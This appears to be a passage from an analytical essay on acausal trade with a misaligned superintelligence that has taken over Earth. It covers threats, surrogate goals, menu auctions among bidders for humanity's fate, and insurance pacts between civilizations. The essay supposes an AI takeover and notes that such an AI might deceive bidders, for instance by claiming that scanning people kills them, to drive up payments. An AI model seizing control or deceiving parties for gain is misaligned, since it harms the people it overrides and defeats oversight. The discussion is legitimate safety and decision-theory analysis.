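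Someone who refuses threats also has to refuse when giving in looks better. Once a threatener is about to torture someone, giving in may prevent it, while refusing only supports a policy whose benefits lie elsewhere. Anthony DiGiovanni described a similar problem in the comments on Matolcsi's post, in which a traveller gets a ride by promising to pay the driver at a cash machine. Once there, the traveller would be better off not paying, but being someone who would pay was an advantage earlier. Updateless decision theory recommends paying the driver and, by similar reasoning, refusing many threats. Wei Dai wrote in the same thread that he no longer fully endorsed the theory because of its open problems, though he knew of no better specific approach. The case for refusal therefore relies on a part of decision theory that even sympathetic writers consider unfinished.

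### Giving threateners something else to threaten

Researchers have proposed surrogate goals as a defence for when someone makes a threat anyway. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that threateners will target it instead of what the agent originally cared about.

A friendly civilization could change its values so that it minded a worthless statue slightly more than the torture of humans. A threatener would then get more by threatening to build the statue than by threatening torture. If the civilization refused and the threatener carried out the threat, there would be a statue and nobody would suffer. The civilization need not become any more willing to give in, so the threatener gains little from the change and loses little by going along with it.

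The new concern has to be genuine, or at least affect the civilization's decisions as a genuine one would. If a threatener predicted that the civilization would not care about the statue, it would go back to threatening humans. The civilization would also need to adopt the concern before the threat arrived. If other friendly civilizations did not do the same, a threatener could still threaten humans to pressure them.

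Surrogate goals have no effect on a sincere hostile buyer, who has no use for the statue. In the auction example, a surrogate might redirect the AI's demand for 8 extra planets, but someone would still have to match the hostile buyer's bid of 2 planets.

### Promises made too early

The commenter Buck thought that Matolcsi should commit only to thinking carefully about the argument after superintelligence arrives, and to carrying out his scheme if it still seems good. He argued that "acausal trade is potentially really scary" and that unnecessarily strong commitments could be a mistake. Greenblatt thought that no commitment was needed except under fairly narrow assumptions.

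Matolcsi had wanted a commitment because he did not trust his future self. A million years after surviving, he might no longer feel strongly about people in doomed branches and prefer to keep his ten planets. But he agreed that acausal trade could be frightening without a good way to handle blackmail, and that he should not make a blanket commitment. He suggested promising to go ahead if no serious new downsides had appeared and the costs and benefits still looked roughly as they did in 2024.

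A conditional promise lets those offering the reward refuse it to an AI that never wanted Earth and threatened people only to get rewarded. If they instead promised to reward any AI that spares its humans, they would have to reward that one too.

The drawback is that an honest AI cannot be sure of its reward. Turchin thought that a young AI unable to tell whether humans would keep their word would assign a 0.5 chance that they would, and still want the deal. That halves the expected value of a ten-planet reward. For a paperclipper to give up one planet, it would then have to think the probability of being in a friendly simulation was above about 17%, instead of 9%.

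Wei Dai doubted that either kind of promise would count for much. He compared it to a child vowing to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, a vow the child would ignore as an adult. Matolcsi thought the adult would usually keep the promise if it concerned only a hundred-millionth of the money. Wei Dai answered that people today get less from each extra dollar, but future utilitarians spending resources directly on their final goals would not, so giving up the same fraction would matter more to them.

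His doubt about commitments applies to threats too. People today can no more bind their descendants to refuse blackmail than to pay for Earth, and a threatener will care what the descendants would actually do.

### What a sincere hostile bidder might accept instead

A sincere hostile buyer might still agree to a substitute. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi considered AIs with goals he would think it immoral to support by giving them ten planets. If an AI loved fox hunting, he would instead offer it thirty planets on condition that it hunted only robot foxes that felt nothing. The AI might find robot foxes less authentic, but the extra planets could make up for that. The same approach could work with a hostile buyer who wants to use humans for something but does not insist on real suffering.

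Offers like this also risk rewarding agents for having terrible goals. An AI that got its goals from training did not choose them to attract an offer, so making it one is a trade. If an AI adopted a cruel goal because it expected such an offer, making the offer would reward a threat, even if the goal had since become sincere. Friendly bidders would have to consider how the AI came to have its goal, as well as whether the goal is sincere.

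Hostile civilizations could also have a reason to hold back without being offered anything in return. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* starts from Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, that an agent should cooperate with others who reason similarly enough because its own choice makes them more likely to choose the same. In a large universe, a civilization that takes distant civilizations' values into account makes them more likely to do the same for it.

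In the earlier example, the hostile buyer would gain 2 from harming the humans, while the two friendly bidders together would lose 16. If the buyer wants others to respect its own values elsewhere, it should weigh these losses and leave the humans alone. Nobody would then have to pay the AI to prevent the sale. This works only if the buyer reasons enough like the others for its choice to be evidence about theirs, and if it cares about something they could help with.

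Matolcsi expected that some AIs might want things that allow no meaningful compromise, and some buyers might too. If a buyer wants these particular people to suffer, will not accept an imitation, and has no interest in cooperating with others, friendly bidders can stop it only by offering the AI more.

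## Whether friendly bidders would prevail

The largest offer won't necessarily win, because most bidders would accept more than one outcome. Altruists, the friendly bidders who care about humans for the humans' own sake, may want a free Earth but prefer an archive of scans to paperclips. A collector may want the archive but offer a little for a living population. The AI will compare the total that all the bidders would offer for each outcome.

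Bernheim and Whinston studied auctions of this kind in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (1986). Each bidder submits a menu of what it will pay for each action the auctioneer could take. The auctioneer then picks one action and collects what each bidder offered for it. Their example is government construction contracting, where the thing for sale is partly divisible or hard to define. They did not model an auctioneer that is a misaligned AI, and the numbers used here to illustrate that case are invented.

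### A free Earth or an archive

Suppose the AI gives up 1 unit of value if it leaves humans free on Earth, and 0.01 units if it keeps only an archive. It discounts the value it places on each offer for the chance that the bidder does not exist.

| Outcome | Altruists offer | Collectors offer | Cost to the AI | Gain to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free Earth | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Archive only | 1 | 2.5 | 0.01 | 3.49 |
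| Free Earth and a copied scan | 3 | 2.5 | 1.01 | 4.49 |

If the AI has to choose between a free Earth and an archive, the archive wins by 3.49 to 2.5, although the altruists made the largest single offer. The altruists would pay 2 more for a free Earth than for an archive, but the collectors cancel this out by offering 2 more for the archive. The archive then wins because it costs the AI less. To win, the altruists would have to raise their offer for a free Earth above 3.99.

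The friendly bidders could also win by offering nothing for the archive, which would then bring the AI only 2.49. They lose partly because they are willing to settle for an archive.

The AI gains more by selling both the archive to collectors and humanity's survival to altruists than by selling either alone, provided that the collectors accept a scan of people who go on living and the altruists don't much mind the copy. If the altruists cut their offer to 2.1 because someone else held a copy, the AI would still gain 3.59, slightly more than from selling the archive alone. The altruists might cut their offer much further if they feared that the new owner would torture the copy.

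### What the bidders would actually pay

So far the bidders have offered as much as each outcome is worth to them, but they would rather offer less. In a Nash equilibrium, no bidder can do better by changing its own offers while the others keep theirs. A menu auction usually has many such equilibria, and in some of them the auctioneer chooses poorly. Bernheim and Whinston therefore focus on truthful equilibria, in which the difference between a bidder's offers for two outcomes equals the difference in what those outcomes are worth to it, except that no offer can fall below zero. In these equilibria the auctioneer always picks an efficient action, one that gives the greatest total benefit to the bidders and the auctioneer, minus the costs.

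When the AI cannot sell both, the truthful offers in the example are much lower than the bidders' limits. The altruists offer 2 for a free Earth and nothing for the archive, while the collectors offer 1.01 for the archive and nothing for a free Earth. The AI gains 1 either way and chooses the archive. The altruists could win by offering slightly more than 2, but a free Earth would then leave them slightly less than 1 better off, and they already get that much from an archive the collectors pay for.

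If the AI can sell both the free Earth and the scan, the altruists pay 1, the collectors pay 0.01, and the AI only covers its costs. The AI therefore has a reason to make the two groups compete. It could claim that scanning people kills them, or that no collector would want a scan of people who are still alive. Buyers who could not check these claims might bid against each other unnecessarily.

Two of the model's assumptions fit acausal trade badly: that a bidder loses exactly as much from a payment as the auctioneer gains, and that bidders have unlimited budgets. A distant civilization gives up more than the AI expects to gain, because the AI discounts its offer. Ko's *Menu auctions with non-transferable utilities and budget constraints* extends the model to payments that the two sides value differently and to bidders with limited budgets. With suitably adjusted definitions, the truthful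 equilibria are still coalition-proof, meaning that no group of bidders could profit from a joint change of offers that its own members would then stick to.

The other assumption is that everyone has complete information. Altruists in another universe who didn't know that any collectors existed might offer 1.1 for a free Earth, slightly more than the AI's cost. A collector could then beat them by offering 0.2 for the archive, since the AI would gain 0.19 instead of 0.1. The altruists would lose even if they had been willing to offer 100. Such errors hurt friendly bidders more, because a free Earth costs the AI more than an archive, so a low offer is more likely to fall short.

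### Which aliens would bid?

The real offers depend on how many civilizations care about humans and what those civilizations want for humans. In a second essay from 2022, Soares guessed how good the future would be, by human standards, if a random alien species controlled the part of the universe that humans could have reached. His categories ran from Strong Utopia, which achieves at least 95% of the future's potential value, to Strong Dystopia, which is about as bad as physically possible. A future counts as Pretty Good if it is at least as good as filling the same space with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022, and as a Weak Dystopia if it is worse than empty space.

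Soares also considered a future in which humans never build superintelligence. He gave evolved aliens a 50% chance of taking over, alien-built misaligned AI a 30% chance, and humans a 20% chance of keeping control. Combining these possibilities, he gave relative odds of 1 for Strong Utopia, 5 for Weak Utopia, 7 for Pretty Good, 5 for a mediocre future with much conscious experience, 14 for a mediocre one with little or none, and 1 for Weak Dystopia. He gave Strong Dystopia less than 0.5% in every case.

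Soares also gave odds for the case where humans keep control, so the odds for the aliens can be roughly worked out from his figures. If misaligned AIs always leave a universe without experience, an alien future has about a 40% chance of being Pretty Good, a 50% chance of being mediocre and a 5% chance of being worse than nothing. The two utopias share the remaining few per cent. Soares called his numbers off-the-cuff and unstable, and rounding makes the derived figures even rougher.

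They describe what aliens would do with their own space, which is only indirect evidence of what those aliens would trade for. An alien species could fill its galaxies with good lives and still have no interest in humans. Soares's guess about how aliens would react to meeting humans is more relevant. He thought that most would not be happy to see them, that many would be grudging trading partners who would have killed humans if humans had been weaker, and that a smaller fraction would be friendly. He was highly uncertain about all of this.

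An AI takeover removes part of the reason for the grudging majority. Soares wondered whether aliens would have given up a significant number of galaxies to have Earth paved over before humans expanded, so that they could have humanity's galaxies. Once a misaligned AI holds those galaxies, paving over Earth gains the aliens almost nothing. So a species that would have been an enemy of an expanding humanity might not bid against humans confined to one planet.

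As an example of a friendly bid, Soares imagined humans meeting a species of ant-people who were about to wipe out the Fuzzies, a gentle species in their territory that had not yet developed advanced technology. He thought humans should trade with the ant-people for the Fuzzies' rights, whether or not either species cared about humans. Humans under a misaligned AI would be in the Fuzzies' position, and would need someone else to care enough to trade for them.

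These guesses favour friendly bidders over hostile ones, since Soares thought conscious, sadistic aliens would be fairly rare. They are less encouraging about collectors. He put the odds at two or three to one against most advanced alien species being sentient, and gave a one in four chance that his thinking on the subject contained huge mistakes. An alien that feels nothing could still find human minds interesting, but it may not care whether they are running or in storage. Soares's most common kind of alien had no experience of its own but still did something worthwhile with its galaxies. If such a species bid for humans, it might be as satisfied with an archive as with a free Earth.

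### Letting others pay

Altruists also have a free-rider problem that many collectors do not. If one civilization trades for a free Earth, every other civilization that cares about humans gets what it wanted without giving anything in return. A museum that wants its own copy of the scans has to trade for one.

Suppose three altruistic civilizations would each pay up to 0.9 for a free Earth, which again costs the AI 1, and a collector would pay up to 1.5 for an archive. The free Earth is the efficient choice because it yields 2.7 − 1 = 1.7, while the archive yields 1.49. In the truthful equilibrium, the three civilizations pay 2.49 between them and win. If any one of them contributed nothing, the other two could offer at most 1.8 and would lose.

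But in another equilibrium, all three offer nothing and the collector gets the archive for 0.01. No altruist can change this alone, since 0.9 does not cover the AI's cost. They could change it together, and each would then want to keep paying, so this equilibrium is not coalition-proof. Civilizations that can talk to each other should be able to avoid it. Those in separate universes would have to predict that the others would contribute.

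Uncertainty makes free-riding more tempting. If a civilization sees only a 1% chance that its contribution will decide the outcome, it has reason to offer no more than 1% of what a free Earth is worth to it. With thousands of altruists, each might expect the others to offer enough without it.

Humans who aligned their AI in nearby branches of history are better placed to avoid free-riding than a mixed group of aliens. They would decide by nearly the same reasoning, so humans in a branch that held back should expect most of the others to hold back too. Some rivals also have a free-rider problem. Collectors who want no living humans anywhere all benefit if one of them trades for it, and the same is true of hostile civilizations that want humans punished. On balance, though, free-riding favours the rivals who want something for themselves.

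### An insurance pact between species

One remedy is to rescue only those who would have given resources to rescue others. A commenter on Soares's first 2022 essay expected the branches with aligned AI to use a sizeable fraction of their resources to help the less fortunate ones. The commenter suggested that they might adopt a more general strategy, a "mutual insurance pact of evolved minds", in which species that survived their own AI would trade resources to the misaligned AIs that had defeated other members.

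Greenblatt defended a similar scheme in the thread under Matolcsi's post, and Soares restated it to check his understanding. Under this scheme, a mature civilization would search the multiverse for species that had died, verify that they would have made the same payments if they had survived, and then pay off the AIs that killed them. A species that would have kept its resources for itself would get nothing, which removes the reward for free-riding.

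The pact requires that enough members survive. Greenblatt asked Soares to consider all the civilizations that looked about as competent as humanity. He understood Soares to put the chance of an AI takeover on Earth at about 85%. Greenblatt thought that even in the worst tenth of cases, more than 0.1% of these civilizations would keep control of their universes, and that this should easily be enough to rescue the rest.

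If exactly 0.1% of civilizations survive, there are 999 lost civilizations for each survivor. If an AI loses one part in five billion of its resources by sparing its population, which is Ord's figure for a year's delay, each survivor must give up about one part in five million of its own resources to compensate the AIs for sparing all 999. A budget of one part in a million would cover every lost civilization as long as at least one civilization in 5,000 survived.

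Soares's estimate allowed for rivals. He supposed that members would spend a millionth of their resources, that one in a thousand would survive, and that the AI would demand a thousand times the resources it gave up, to allow for distance, transaction fees and competing offers. The lost civilizations would then get about a trillionth of their universes. That is about what Greenblatt suggested might be needed to preserve people only as stored minds, but too little for even a month's delay for shelters.

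With the same budget and survival rate, the pact could pay for a month's delay if the AI charged up to about 60 times its cost, and for a year's delay if it charged up to about five times. Rivals who raised the price of humans tenfold could therefore prevent a free Earth but not shelters.

Soares also objected that the members' failures might be closely linked. Much of the probability he gave to human extinction came from worlds where a far more competent civilization could handle AI but Earth was nowhere near doing so. Aliens who looked as doomed as humans would then mostly be doomed too, and pooling with them would help little more than pooling with all the branches of human history from the last 12,000 years. If only one member in a billion survived, each survivor would need to give up about a fifth of what it owned to cover a year's delay for the rest.

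He also doubted that inhuman aliens would bid for the right thing. They might bid for each person to have freedom and a budget of wishes, in a way that many people would not survive. A friendly bid can therefore go wrong even when it wins. Such mistakes could also split the friendly bidders, if some bid for a free Earth and others for something they wrongly thought was better. Menus reduce this problem because a bidder can make offers for both outcomes.

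Where it works, the pact favours friendly bidders over most of their rivals because it secures what a lost species would have wanted for itself, and a species has no reason to insure itself against being left free. Collectors could pool their resources too, but a surviving collector has lost nothing that such a pact would restore.

### Would competent aliens join?

Soares and Greenblatt disagreed about whether more competent civilizations would accept members like humanity. Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumour who asks to join a cancer insurance pool. Greenblatt replied that people would want to join the pool at age ten, before they started smoking.

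He gave another example, a society of selfish people who each have a one in ten chance of becoming rich enough to own a galaxy. At age ten, they can promise a millionth of any such fortune in return for very good health insurance if they stay poor. Many would take the deal. Similarly, suppose planets each saw a 50% chance of takeover, but could think a little longer and learn whether their own chance was nearly zero or nearly one. All of them would prefer to make the deal before finding out.

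Soares thought the offer was good only for civilizations that decide without considering how competent they are. He compared it to a contract that becomes void if anyone reads the fine print. A civilization able to think about the offer properly would suspect that others were trying to fleece it. It could get better insurance terms from parties that can examine its reasoning and base their own decisions on it, which humans cannot do.

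Greenblatt answered that the scheme does not depend on fooling anyone more competent. Soares himself estimated that humanity had perhaps a 15% chance of avoiding takeover, so it might turn out to be one of the civilizations that give up resources in the trade. People today do not need to work out the terms, as long as their successors make good choices in the worlds where they survive.

Another commenter in the thread pointed out that the aligned AI a civilization eventually built would make the deal, not the civilization's founders. Such an AI can see distant civilizations and reason well about them. Its reasoning does not depend closely on how competent its makers were, so it could set their competence aside more easily than they could. This seems to weaken the comparison with fine print, though the AI would still need a reason to set their competence aside once it knew that its side had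 survived.

The same commenter noted that a party buying insurance wants partners who turn out to exist, because it is trying to avoid a bad result. Parties with other motives might accept a risky deal if its average outcome was good enough. The commenter guessed that humans had a 30% chance of surviving a misaligned AI to a substantial extent through some kind of insurance trade, if nothing that took fewer resources had already saved them.

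One obstacle the commenter lists puts friendly bidders at a disadvantage. An aligned AI might restrict what its trading partners could do with the resources it pays them, as Matolcsi would by forbidding torture, and this could make the payment much less valuable. If such restrictions reduced its value by a third, an offer of 3 would count as only 2 in the auction. A rival without scruples could pay without restrictions.

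Soares questioned whether insurance payments would be large enough to make much difference to what people should expect to experience, though he did not claim they would be zero. He thought they would matter less than aliens buying scans at the border or a broad coalition of kind civilizations, including surviving humans, paying for humanity to have some sort of epilogue. If he is right about insurance, friendly bids shrink without rival bids growing. If Greenblatt is right, friendly bidders could include species that have no particular affection for humans and pay only because they would have wanted the same help.

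### Acting on everyone's values

Evidential cooperation in large worlds is a more developed form of the superrationality described in Oesterheld's paper. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose a player faces a near-copy of itself, and the two are almost certain to choose alike. Cooperating then looks better, because each would get $10 if both cooperated but only $1 if both defected.

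Unlike most acausal trade, this does not require each side to predict whether the other will reciprocate. An agent's choice may have little influence on any one distant civilization. But with a million civilizations and a one-in-a-thousand chance of influencing each, the agent would expect to influence about a thousand, and could be fairly sure of influencing many if the chances were independent.

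An AI that cooperated in this way would act on a compromise between its own values and those of its partners. If it gave everyone's gains equal weight, it would make the same calculation as in the auction, with benefits in place of payments. It would choose the archive over a free Earth, and both together over either alone. But nobody would have to pay for Earth in particular, so altruists could not rely on each other to pay for it. If the compromise did not weight its members by wealth, a civilization that cared a great deal about humans but owned little would also have more influence than it could in an auction.

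The compromise would include odd wishes as well as kind ones. If enough distant agents found green triangles funny and wanted some in this part of the universe, a cooperating AI would have a reason to make them. It could put them on another planet so that, like obelisks, they need not threaten Earth.

Acausal trade cannot satisfy wishes that someone has to enjoy in person. An AI cannot give ice cream to a civilization it will never reach, or a zoo to someone in another universe who wants to visit it. Altruists only want humans to be free, wherever that happens. This favours them over zookeepers and museums that want to own a copy, though not over collectors who want an archive to exist or want no human to live in poor conditions.

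The agents also need to find the same compromise, although they have different options and may disagree about what counts as doing nothing. A paperclipper might see turning Earth into paperclips as the default and expect credit for any restraint, while the altruists would see turning Earth into paperclips as an attack. Defenders of the idea suggest that agents could avoid much of this problem by making one general commitment to benefit the combined values of everyone they cooperate with. They know of unpublished arguments that the differences in options make the whole approach irrelevant.

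The commenter who gave insurance a 30% chance gave a 15% chance that humans survive through something like evidential cooperation, and another 10% to schemes that look similar but differ in important ways. Soares seemed to expect less from compromises across worlds. Discussing whether humans should give alien neighbours some of their stars, he guessed that such bargains would lose too much to friction and that each party would keep what it could get in its own branch. If the same held for a misaligned AI, neither altruists nor collectors would get anything from it through such bargains. If finding partners took a fixed amount of resources, that would also be harder to justify for a deal over one planet than for a deal over many stars, unless the AI could spend them once and then make many small concessions.
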